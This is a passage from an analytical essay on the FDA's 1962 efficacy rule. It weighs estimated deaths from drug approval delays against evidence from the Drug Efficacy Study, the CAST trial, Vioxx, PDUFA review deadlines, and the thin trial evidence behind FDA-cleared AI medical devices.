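Uptake is the share of eligible patients who would actually take the drug. Suppose that 400,000 Americans are eligible for a beta-blocker after a heart attack, and that treating 1,000 of them for a year prevents 25 deaths. With full uptake the drug saves 400,000 × 0.025, or 10,000 lives a year, which is the top of the FDA's range for timolol. The toll then depends on the other two terms:

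| Uptake | Delay of 7 months | Delay of 3 years | Delay of 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 5,800 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| 50 percent | 2,900 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| 20 percent | 1,200 | 6,000 | 14,000 |

The largest figure is about sixty times the smallest, even though every cell uses the same estimate of how well the drug works.

Sam Kazman argues in *Deadly Overcaution*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, that estimates of the deaths caused by a drug's delay should use the uptake the drug eventually reaches, not its low uptake just after approval. If approval comes nine months late, every later stage of adoption also comes nine months late. This is a good argument, but eventual uptake is still below 100 percent, and the argument assumes that adoption starts with approval. Gieringer concedes that it sometimes doesn't. Doctors underused drugs for high blood pressure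 for more than a decade after the first approvals, until a public education campaign in the 1970s.

The years of delay depend on what would have happened under a different policy. The seven-month figure assumes that the FDA could have approved timolol on the day the trial appeared, without any review. The seven-year figure assumes that the evidence of 1974 was good enough to act on, or that somebody would have run the decisive trial sooner. Wardell had some support for the idea of an earlier trial, because regulators could also hold up research. In 1969, he reports, an FDA reviewer blocked the drug company Squibb from testing whether aspirin prevented second heart attacks. The FDA kept asking for more data until Squibb gave up. Five years later the government began a $16 million study of the same question.

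The estimate of deaths from the delay also has to account for treatment patients could already get. Propranolol had been on the American market since 1968, and doctors could legally prescribe it after a heart attack. If 20 percent of eligible patients would have taken a beta-blocker once it was approved for this use, and 5 percent were already taking one, the delay deprived only 15 percent of patients of treatment, and the seven-year toll falls from 14,000 to 10,500. Gieringer mentions this alternative in a footnote and replies that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses.

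Kazman applied the same method to other drugs. Streptokinase dissolves blood clots, and injecting it into a vein cut hospital deaths among heart attack patients by 18 percent. With 700,000 patients a year, of whom 9 percent died in hospital, that comes to about 11,000 lives a year, or 22,000 over the FDA's two-year review. His estimate for misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers in people taking anti-inflammatory drugs, is weaker because he assumed that a 94 percent reduction in ulcers would reduce deaths from bleeding equally. This gave him 8,000 to 15,000 deaths during a review of nine and a half months.

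Later writers have mostly quoted the largest numbers. Williams credits Kazman with a figure of 100,000 victims of the beta-blocker delay, which would match Wardell's 10,000 lives a year over the ten years Kazman gives for the delay, 1967 to 1976. But the earliest clinical evidence Gieringer cites that the drugs prevent second heart attacks dates from 1974, so for most of those years nobody knew they had this benefit. In a later column at The Daily Signal, Williams reached 100,000 again, this time from a claim that the first approved drug might save up to 17,000 people a year.

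### Gieringer's tally of lives lost and saved

Examples of single drugs can mislead, because critics of delay tend to pick the ones that turned out well. Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford University, tried to estimate the effect of delay on all new drugs and compare it with the disasters that caution had prevented. He counted deaths and injuries because he doubted that a drug company's revenues measured health.

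He started with American death rates for diseases in which new drugs had made a difference, which fell substantially between 1950 and 1977. He subtracted the declines that had begun before the drugs arrived, asked physicians and pharmacologists how much of the remainder was due to medicine, and estimated that by 1977 it was preventing 50 to 102 deaths a year for every 100,000 people. Nearly three-quarters of this reduction came from treating high blood pressure and preventing strokes.

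The improvement averaged about 1.9 to 3.8 deaths per 100,000 people each year over 27 years, or 3,700 to 7,600 deaths a year in a population of 200 million. If every new drug had arrived a year late, patients in any given year would have had the previous year's medicine, and that many more of them would have died. Over a decade, a one-year delay would therefore cause 37,000 to 76,000 deaths, or 32,000 to 65,000 without the tuberculosis drugs, whose breakthrough came before 1950. The FDA took an average of 8 to 19 months to review important drugs at the time, so Gieringer's final range was 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade.

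To estimate the benefit of American caution, he listed every new-drug accident worldwide since 1950 that had killed or disabled at least 100 people. Together they caused about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 disabling injuries, including 1,000 American deaths and 1,000 American injuries. Most of the casualties came from thalidomide, from a concentrated asthma inhaler used in Britain and other countries, and from clioquinol, a diarrhea remedy that caused nerve damage in Japan. If Americans had suffered at the same rate as people in other developed countries, he estimated, there would have been one more thalidomide-scale disaster every two or three decades. He put the benefit at 5,000 casualties prevented per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.

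The comparison favors the FDA in two ways. Gieringer counted both the injuries and the deaths that caution prevented, but only the deaths from delay. He also left out drugs that companies never developed. Klein and Tabarrok cite him for a toll in the hundreds of thousands, but his method supports that figure only near the top of his range and over more than one decade.

His method has a more serious weakness. As Gieringer acknowledges, most of the drugs behind his mortality figures won approval before 1962, when reviews were short, so he estimated how many deaths a delay would have caused if it had applied to them. He then assumed that later drugs were just as valuable. He also counted the whole review as avoidable, although a review saves some lives when it stops a harmful drug or finds the right dose of a good one. The tally supports the view that months of delay on an important drug can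 cause thousands of deaths, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people the 1962 law killed.

A recent estimate puts the worldwide death toll of the 1962 efficacy rule at about 102 million by 2024, with a range of 37 million to 214 million, but every assumption behind it favors a high toll. The figure depends on counting as pure delay the whole time between a drug passing its safety tests and its approval. That time averages 8.2 years, more than five times the longest review in Gieringer's calculation. The estimate also includes a further 416 million future deaths, on the assumption that the rule has delayed the end of disease by 8.2 years.

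Efficacy trials, which test whether drugs work, take up most of those years. Wardell reported that only about one in ten drugs that entered human testing won approval. Without the trials, patients would have had the good drug earlier, but also the nine others, and doctors could not have told them apart. The 102 million also includes deaths in countries that made their own rules, such as Britain.

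### Why officials would err toward delay

The critics think the FDA would keep making this mistake because, as in the story of little Tommy, officials take the blame only for deaths that people can trace to a drug. In remarks that Econlib reproduces, Milton Friedman said that if an official turns down a drug that would have saved millions, "nobody's going to know about those millions of lives".

The effect on decisions can be large. In the earlier example of a heart drug that would either save 1,000 people a year or kill 200, an official who weighed all deaths equally would approve it if the chance that it was good exceeded one in six. If the official instead fears blame for one death from an approved drug as much as blame for 20 deaths from delay, the 200 deaths count as 4,000, and the threshold rises to 4,000 ÷ 5,000, or four fifths. An honest, well-informed official could still hold back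 a drug that is three times as likely to be good as harmful.

Two FDA officials described this pressure. The critics often quote Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner, though they rejected his views on the shortage of new ideas. According to Kazman, Schmidt could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the FDA for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about its approvals were too frequent to count. Henry Miller, who worked at the agency from 1979 to 1994, led the team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Klein and Tabarrok write that Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

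The FDA approved propranolol for angina based on 13 published studies. A consultant then told a House subcommittee that all 13 had unacceptable defects, and the subcommittee accused the agency of breaking the law. Wardell thought that the consultant was plainly wrong and that the approval had come at least six years late. But an official who watched those hearings would have learned that approving a useful drug could get the agency into trouble.

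This is strong evidence about the direction of the pressure, but it doesn't show how much the pressure changed decisions. Congress also did not always push in the same direction. In 1979 it held hearings on drug lag, and the FDA responded with a faster track for important drugs. According to Gieringer, reforms cut approval times for such drugs by as much as 40 percent.

### The AIDS protests

AIDS patients were organized, many had little time left, and some smuggled in medicines from abroad. Officials told these patients, whose disease was incurable, that withholding unapproved drugs was for their own protection. Kazman writes that their 1988 demonstration at FDA headquarters was the first time the agency had faced its victims in a mass protest.

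The FDA made several concessions during the crisis. It let patients take some promising drugs before final approval, allowed individuals to import small amounts of unapproved foreign drugs, and began to accept data from trials run by community clinics. It had also reviewed AZT, the first AIDS drug, in a record 107 days. Kazman regarded these reforms as minor and expected them to fade, but they fit the theory well because the agency moved faster on a disease whose patients could make themselves seen. He thought that less organized patients with other diseases would go on waiting.

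### Prescribing without the FDA's approval

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but doctors may also prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing. For these new uses, the law works roughly as it did before 1962, because the FDA has checked that the drug is safe but not that it works. Klein and Tabarrok see this as a natural experiment, and report that most hospital patients receive some drug off-label. Amoxicillin, for example, is an antibiotic that the FDA approved for respiratory infections, and it became a standard treatment for stomach ulcers without passing the agency's efficacy trials for that use.

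The economist Howard Beales found in 1996 that off-label uses appeared in the *U.S. Pharmacopoeia*, a standard reference work, an average of 2.5 years before the FDA recognized them. Tabarrok argues that it is inconsistent to trust doctors with the second use of a drug but not the first. Since nobody proposes to ban off-label prescribing, he concludes, the law should drop the efficacy requirement. Gieringer and Kazman similarly propose that the FDA keep testing and rating drugs but let patients buy unapproved ones with a prominent warning on the label.

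The argument has a gap because Beales's 2.5 years apply only to uses that the FDA eventually accepted, leaving out any that doctors adopted early and later found useless. Off-label drugs have also been through trials for their first use, so doctors have information about doses and side effects that they would not have for an entirely new drug.

Off-label prescribing also weakens the critics' best example. If doctors readily prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, many heart attack patients could have had propranolol in the 1970s, and the FDA's slowness over timolol caused far fewer than 45,000 deaths. If doctors hold back until the FDA approves a use, as Gieringer says, the toll is higher, but the off-label market is a poor substitute for approval. Wardell and Lasagna report that lidocaine was a first-choice drug for irregular heart rhythms for some years before the FDA approved that use, but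 also that doctors who prescribed other drugs off-label worried about malpractice suits. Off-label prescribing could not help patients whose drug had no American approval at all, such as the asthma patients who could have used salbutamol.

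## The case that proof before sale protects patients

Critics of the 1962 law cite off-label prescribing as evidence that doctors can judge a drug without the FDA's help. Before 1962, doctors had to judge every drug's efficacy without that help, and the law's defenders draw much of their evidence from the results.

### The Drug Efficacy Study

The law required the FDA to review the drugs it had accepted since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. There were more than 3,400, so the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to make a first assessment. According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, an article on reforming the FDA, 180 specialists on 30 panels read the manufacturers' submissions, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They rated each claim a company made for a drug on a scale from "effective" to "ineffective". Their final report, published in 1969, covered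 the claims for 80 percent of the medicines Americans used, according to *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969), an article in *Science*.

According to Waxman's *A History of Adverse Drug Experiences* (2003), companies had promoted the drugs for about 16,000 uses, and the panels found that 80 percent of those uses lacked adequate evidence. The FDA then ruled on each drug, and by 1984 it had concluded that 1,099 of 3,443, or 32 percent, had not been shown to work for any use. Those drugs had to leave the market, including some that had been among the 200 best sellers. Many of the others lost some of their advertised uses.

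Missing evidence doesn't prove that a drug is useless, and the 80 percent figure partly reflects how little testing companies had done. The 32 percent figure is better evidence that drugs were useless, because a company could have saved its drug with a good trial and usually had years to run one.

The review also affects Peltzman's estimate. If 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, as his expert ratings suggested, the country lost about 24 effective drugs a year. If instead 32 percent of the earlier drugs were ineffective and all the later ones worked, the number of effective drugs fell from about 29 a year to 16, a loss roughly half as large. The true loss is probably in between, because most products launched in the 1950s were combinations or copies of older drugs, and entirely new drugs may have done better in the review.

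Removing useless drugs from the market took much longer than allowing them onto it. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision as recent as May 2026, on tablets that combine estrogen with an androgen. A few cases remain open, and a drug may stay on sale until its case closes. Klein and Tabarrok called false approval self-correcting, but correction depends on visible injuries. A useless drug may cause none, and patients who stay ill will usually blame the illness rather than the drug.

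### Why companies had not run the trials

In 2002, the FDA suggested that recent court rulings on free speech might conflict with many of its limits on advertising. Waxman, a Democratic congressman who had written several drug laws, responded by defending the efficacy rule with testimony from the hearings that preceded the 1962 law.

Witnesses had told Congress that companies rarely ran adequate trials of efficacy when no law required them. Louis Lasagna, who later wrote with Wardell about the harm done by drug lag, testified that "adequately controlled comparisons of these drugs are almost impossible to find." Another expert checked the seven sources cited in an advertisement. Two were awaiting publication, and three were private communications with the company. The advertisement misrepresented the sixth and distorted the results of the seventh, which had no control group. Few family doctors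 had time to check sources this way.

The government could sue over a false claim, but the drug stayed on sale while officials prepared the case. Cases against misleading advertisements that closed between 1955 and 1957 took from several months to nine years, and by then the companies had moved on to new claims.

Waxman's most persuasive example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. Between five and ten million American women received it. In 1953 an independent study found that it did not prevent miscarriages, yet companies kept promoting it and doctors kept prescribing it. In 1970 researchers began to connect it with reproductive abnormalities in the women's sons and daughters, including hundreds of cases of a rare vaginal cancer. The FDA warned against its use during pregnancy in 1971.

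Nobody knew of these dangers when DES went on sale, so a better safety review might well have missed them. An efficacy trial would still have kept DES away from pregnant women by showing that it didn't work. So although the efficacy rule would not have stopped thalidomide, it protects patients from the unknown dangers of useless drugs.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The victims of a bad drug can be hard to see, contrary to what the critics assume. This was true of two heart drugs of the 1980s, encainide and flecainide.

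A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and causes extra beats, and patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths. The FDA had approved both drugs for sale by 1987, although nobody had tested whether patients who took them lived longer. A pilot study of 500 patients ended in 1986 but was too small to answer that question, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government agency, then paid for a full trial, which began enrolling patients in June 1987.

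The investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. They first gave each patient one of the drugs openly, to see whether it reduced the extra beats. To continue, a patient had to tolerate the drug and have at least 80 percent fewer extra beats and 90 percent fewer short runs of rapid beats, according to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed this test. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. The trial also included a third drug, moricizine.

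The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these results after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7 percent) | 22 (3.0 percent) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5 percent) | 9 (1.2 percent) |

Patients taking the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped that part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators continued to test moricizine against placebo, but later stopped that trial early too because of excess deaths.

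### Why doctors had not noticed

Doctors had seen that patients whose extra heartbeats responded to a drug lived longer than those whose extra heartbeats did not. David Rind, a physician who was then a hospital trainee, recalls in Sensible Medicine's *Most Important* that he asked the specialists how they knew the drug was responsible for the longer survival. The patients who responded might simply have had healthier hearts.

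Suppose that doctors try a drug on 1,000 patients and it suppresses the extra beats in 750. Without treatment, 3 percent of these 750 would die within ten months, compared with 12 percent of the other 250, whose hearts are in worse condition. The doctors keep the 750 on the drug, and 7.7 percent of them die. Because 12 percent of the other patients die, the doctors conclude that the drug cuts deaths by a third. It has actually killed about 35 people, but only a comparison with similar patients who did not take the drug could show this.

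An individual doctor would have had little chance of noticing the harm. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with 40 such patients would lose about three on the drug over ten months and one without it, and many people die after heart attacks anyway. Rind describes a man of 35, awaiting a heart transplant, who died the night after he started taking encainide in 1988. Rind told the family that the drug was the most likely cause, because doctors already knew that these drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse. But one such death could not show that the drugs killed more patients than they saved. Even in the trial, nobody could tell which of the 56 deaths in the treated group were the 34 or so that the drugs caused.

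An early warning came in a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a related drug, in which nine of 49 treated patients died, compared with one on placebo. The investigators attributed the deaths to chance. The company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results did not appear until 1993, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

It is hard to say how many people the drugs killed. In *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore put the toll above American combat deaths in Korea or Vietnam. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997) tested this claim against national death rates. Coronary deaths fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no temporary rise as sales of the drugs rose and fell. That was enough to rule out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

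Moore's figure looks much too high, but the test could have missed a toll in the hundreds or low thousands of deaths a year. An extra 1,000 deaths a year would have raised the death rate by only about 0.4 per 100,000, at a time when it was falling by four or five per 100,000 each year. The new drugs had also mostly replaced older ones of the same general type, so if the older drugs were equally dangerous, the switch would not have changed the death rate.

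### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib), an arthritis painkiller, in 1999. An early trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to an unproven protective effect of naproxen. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after further studies linked the drug to heart attacks and strokes.

David Graham, of the FDA's drug safety office, led a study of how much heart disease Vioxx had caused. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death in patients treated* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) matched members of a large health plan who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar members who had not, and compared which painkillers each group had been taking. Applying the extra risk to everyone who had used Vioxx in the United States, the study estimated 88,000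 to 140,000 additional cases of serious coronary heart disease. Graham thought that up to 40 percent of these might have been fatal, according to HealthDay's *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease* (2005). Forty percent of 140,000 would be 56,000 deaths.

This calculation uses the same kind of multiplication as the estimates of deaths from the beta-blocker delay, and it is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Nobody can identify the individual victims either, because doctors can't tell which heart attacks a drug caused. If a drug raises the rate of heart attacks by half, it causes a third of the heart attacks among its users.

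The Vioxx estimate also shows a gap in Gieringer's tally of lives lost and saved. He could count only the drug accidents that somebody had noticed, so his tally would miss deaths that occurred because a drug slightly raised the rate of a common disease. His figure for deaths from delay was a statistical estimate that did not require identifying individual victims.

### The official reply on drug lag

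FDA Commissioner Schmidt conceded in *Time* magazine's *The drug lag* that some drugs reached other countries first, though few people at the agency supported Wardell and Lasagna's report. Donald Kennedy, a neurophysiologist who ran the agency from 1977 to 1979, argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1978 that many of the drugs Americans were waiting for added little to those they already had, and that some drugs available abroad had proved harmful.

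Kennedy's first point is a fair criticism of simple counts such as Wardell's, which gave a breakthrough the same weight as another drug of a familiar type. Practolol, the beta-blocker that Wardell had wanted Americans to have despite its side effects, supports Kennedy's second point.

Neither point excuses delays to important drugs. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, a 1980 report by Congress's auditors, found that approval took 20 months on average, with the FDA accounting for 17 of them. Other countries had approved some important drugs faster. The FDA planned to cut approval time for such drugs by a quarter, but they would still have taken 15 months.

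### Knowledge and trust

In *Confidence Games* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter defends premarket approval by arguing that regulation not only keeps bad drugs out but also helps create the market for medicines, because people buy them only if they expect them to be reasonably safe and to work.

The reasoning resembles the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of used cars, which Carpenter cites. Suppose a drug that works is worth $60 to a patient, a useless one is worth nothing, and either costs $45. If a third of the drugs are useless and nobody can tell which, a drug is worth $40 on average, so a careful patient buys none. If a regulator removes the useless third, every remaining drug is worth $60, and the patient buys. The makers of good drugs also gain. They could try to prove their claims themselves, but the advertisement with seven citations suggests that doctors had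 trouble telling real proof from imitation.

Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010) model this idea formally in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*. A regulator decides whether a product may enter the market after seeing experiments whose results are unbiased and unpredictable. They study how this changes consumers' beliefs about the products on sale. These conditions matter because buyers learn nothing from approval if a company can arrange the result.

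Requiring proof before sale also produces knowledge that companies otherwise have little reason to seek. A company that tests its drug voluntarily risks a result that ruins sales, while a competitor that runs no trial does not. A law that requires trials from everyone removes the competitor's advantage.

Peltzman's data give this theory little support. Greater trust should have raised the initial demand for new drugs, but that demand fell after 1962. Although the FDA's limits on what companies could claim may explain the fall, any gain in trust was too small to offset their effect.

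Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA, emphasizes the agency's reputation among what he calls its audiences, including Congress, the courts, drug companies and the public. A reputation for rigor makes doctors trust an approval. It also makes officials afraid of approving a drug that turns out badly, which helps to explain the delays that critics complain about.

### AI medical devices

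Medical AI software is a current test of how much evidence companies gather when the rules require less. A company can often get such software cleared by showing that it resembles a device already on the market, without running a trial to see whether patients do better.

Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025:

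| | Number of devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100 percent |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5 percent |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9 percent |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital | 3 | 0.2 percent |

Lunde blames the lack of evidence on financial incentives, clearance based on similarity to older devices, and the difficulty of running trials at many hospitals. Other countries often rely on the FDA's clearance, so they have the same problem.

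These figures do not show that the devices harm anyone. Some trials may have been registered under names that could not be linked to the device, and for a program that measures something on a scan, a study of its accuracy may be more useful than a count of deaths. But measuring the immediate effect also once seemed sufficient for encainide and flecainide, which suppressed irregular heartbeats as their makers claimed and were later found to increase deaths among patients who had had heart attacks.

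### Testing without a ban on sale

Critics first reply that the FDA had approved encainide, flecainide and Vioxx. Premarket approval therefore did not prevent the defenders' best examples of invisible harm. Defenders can answer that the FDA required too little evidence, but that supports better trials rather than the system as it was.

Critics also doubt that the old system was very dangerous. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* questions whether the years before 1962 saw any harm comparable to the deaths from delay. This compares recorded deaths with estimated ones, which is unfair, as Vioxx illustrates. The record before 1962 and the figures for AI devices also suggest that, without the FDA, companies would test much less than the Competitive Enterprise Institute expects.

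The critics' better argument is that a government can require or pay for trials without banning sales in the meantime. In the arrhythmia trial, for example, more than 1,700 patients agreed to be randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, even though encainide and flecainide were already on the market. After the results came out, sales of drugs of this type fell by 75 percent. If the drugs had saved lives, as doctors expected, nobody would have died waiting for the trial to end.

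Meanwhile, patients outside the trial went on taking dangerous drugs until it ended. The trial might not have happened if the government had not paid for it, since a company already selling a drug has little to gain from testing it again. Doctors also do not always respond to bad results as quickly as they did in 1989. They went on prescribing DES for years after the 1953 study. When the antibiotic chloramphenicol turned out to cause a sometimes fatal blood disorder, the FDA required a warning on the label, but sales representatives kept recommending the drug for minor infections and demand did not slow.

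Waxman uses the same history to argue against letting patients buy unapproved drugs that carry a warning, a policy Gieringer and Kazman favor. Before 1962, he points out, every doctor already knew that the government had not checked whether drugs worked, but knowing this did not help them pick out the drugs that worked.

The FDA now lets companies sell some drugs for serious diseases on preliminary evidence, provided that they complete their trials later. It approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab this way on very weak evidence. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues that the FDA puts new approvals ahead of these follow-up studies. The paper proposes that a company should lose its right to a fast review if it has not designed the later trial by a meeting shortly before the FDA's decision.

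Under a stricter version, permission to sell would expire unless the company finished its trial by a fixed date. That would give the company a reason to hurry, but officials would sometimes have to withdraw a drug that patients were already using and believed in. During the Drug Efficacy Study, manufacturers fought such withdrawals in hearings and in court, and some of their drugs stayed on sale for decades.

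## What later studies found about faster drug approval

Every estimate of the harm from delay, from Peltzman's to Gieringer's, depended on a guess about what would have happened under a different law. In 1992 Congress changed the law to make the FDA decide faster. The FDA did speed up, and economists could then study what happened to the drugs and to the people who took them.

### The user-fee bargain of 1992

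Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), drug companies pay a fee with each application ($573,500 in 2004), which the FDA spends on reviewing new drugs. In return, the FDA promised to review 90 percent of applications on time, which meant within six months for priority drugs (those that clearly improved on existing treatments) and within 12 months, later cut to ten, for all others. If it missed its targets, it could lose the money that paid its reviewers. By 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

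Approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attributed about two-thirds of the drop, or between six and seven months, to the law. The rest continued a decline that had begun before the law.

The law is the closest thing to an experiment on the speed of American drug approval, but it isn't a clean one because it set deadlines and paid for more staff at the same time. Grabowski and Wang explain in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* that shorter reviews by a fixed staff should miss more dangers, while more reviewers can find more dangers in the same time. Drugs could therefore have become either safer or riskier after 1992. The law also kept the 1962 standard of proof, so it shortened the FDA's review of the trials but not the trials themselves.

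### Life-years gained and lost

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) gives the most favorable assessment of the law. It valued earlier access much as Peltzman had valued missing drugs, by adding up what buyers and producers gained from having each drug on sale sooner. The highest estimate was $31 billion, which the paper converted to 310,000 life-years at about $100,000 per year of life. Even the lowest estimate was well above 100,000 life-years.

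To estimate the harm, they counted the deaths from drugs that companies had submitted under the new law and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and assumed that faster review had caused all of them. They called the result, about 56,000 life-years, an extreme upper bound. On these figures, the gain was at least twice as large as the loss, and perhaps more than five times as large.

The loss and the gain measure different things. The loss counts deaths, while the gain is a sum of money converted into life-years, which includes what people would pay for a more convenient allergy pill. The upper bound on the loss also leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on sale. It may be too low even for withdrawn drugs, since the highest estimate of deaths from Vioxx would alone exceed 56,000 life-years. However, the evidence that led to Vioxx's withdrawal came from studies after its approval, and a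 few more months of review would probably not have revealed the danger.

### Reports of serious reactions

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, measured harm more directly, using the reports of bad reactions that doctors and patients send to the FDA. She studied 310 new chemical entities approved between 1990 and 2001. These drugs drew 96,751 reports of serious reactions, including 17,797 deaths, within two years of approval, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that helped pay for the research. After adjusting for how many people used each drug, their age and medical conditions, and how novel the drug was, Olson found that a review ten months shorter was associated with 12 percent more reports of serious reactions and 11 percent more reports of deaths.

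Eleven percent of 17,797 is about 2,000 deaths, spread over 12 years of approvals. Doctors report only some of the reactions they see, so suppose the true number was ten times as high, or 20,000. Gieringer estimated that a one-year delay causes 3,700 to 7,600 deaths a year. At that rate, getting every drug ten months sooner would have prevented 37,000 to 76,000 deaths over the same 12 years, which favors faster review. But his figures came from the great advances of the 1950s and 1960s. If the drugs of the 1990s saved half as many lives, the low end of his range would be about equal to the 20,000 deaths assumed here for faster review.

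Grabowski and Wang used the same kind of reports for drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002, and found no link between the length of the review and the number of serious reactions after controlling for other factors. Their result may differ from Olson's partly because Olson's sample included drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, whose reviews averaged 31 months, so it had more slow reviews to compare with the fast ones. Since the effect depends on the sample and the controls, it is probably not large.

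Both analyses found that novel drugs caused more reactions, as did drugs that reached the United States soon after their launch abroad. The second finding shows a drawback of ending the drug lag. A trial with 3,000 patients would probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, and doctors discover such reactions only after a drug goes on sale. When British patients got a drug three years earlier, American regulators could learn from what happened to them, as they had learned about thalidomide from Germany and Australia. When a drug goes on sale in America first, its rare dangers are discovered in American patients.

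Counts of safety withdrawals and warnings give no clearer answer. Grabowski and Wang cite work by Berndt that found the same share of new drugs withdrawn before and after 1992. Wolfe (2014), a physician and longtime critic of the FDA, reported in *The BMJ* on research that found an increase in safety withdrawals and in "black box" warnings, the agency's strongest. More warnings could mean that drugs had become more dangerous or that the FDA had become more willing to issue them.

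### Approvals just before a deadline

Carpenter suspected that hurried decisions at the end of a review, whatever its length, led to safety problems. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times, and counted how many later received a black box warning or left the market for safety reasons.

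FDA economists found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that he and his coauthors had left out four or five warnings, and replied that the agency's own records had missed others. These are the corrected figures that KFF Health News gives for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005:

| | Approved near a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drugs | 88 | 226 |
| Later had a severe safety problem | 15 percent | 5 percent |
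| The same share before the correction | 14 percent | 3 percent |

That is about 13 of the 88 drugs, compared with about 11 of the other 226. At the lower rate, four or five of the 88 would have had trouble, so the effect is eight or nine drugs in 12 years.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the test with more data. They found that the deadlines had changed the timing of FDA decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the monthly rate of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law. Across 337 drugs, approval in the last two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a later black box warning by 3.3 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.9. They suspect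 that discussions about warnings and labels, which come late in a review, get cut short.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this too in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was one of the FDA economists who had challenged the earlier figures. After correcting what they considered errors and adding other possible causes to the analysis, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA had an interest in that result, but the objection is serious because so few drugs are involved. If four of the 13 troubled drugs in the 2008 data belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink from 15 percent versus 5 percent to 11 percent versus 7 percent.

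Research on informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, gives Carpenter some support. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economists Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li examined drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators issued 18.6 percent of them in December, more than double the share in an average month. The December rush was larger in years when a regulator had approved few drugs by then, which suggests that officials were trying to finish pending work before the year ended. Drugs approved in the rush led to more hospitalizations and deaths than others, even after the economists adjusted for the disease, the size of the market and the drug's priority status. They roughly estimated the toll at 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year.

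Cohen, Gurun and Li could not observe the patients helped by the hurried approvals. They concede that if regulators are generally too cautious, a rush that lowers the standard for approval could do more good than harm. But it would be odd to lower the standard only in December. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or re-examining some drugs approved in a busy month.

Carpenter's result is evidence against a deadline that puts an agency's budget at risk, though it is often taken as evidence against fast reviews. His comparison puts drugs approved in their fourth month of review in the safer group, even though they were reviewed faster than drugs approved in their sixth. The result is no reason to object to hiring more reviewers so that they finish sooner.

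### How strict the test should be

These findings concern faster approval under an unchanged standard of proof. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, examined the standard itself. A drug normally has to do well enough in a trial that a useless drug would match its result by luck no more than 2.5 percent of the time. This false-approval rate is the same for every disease. They calculated the rate that would do patients the least harm.

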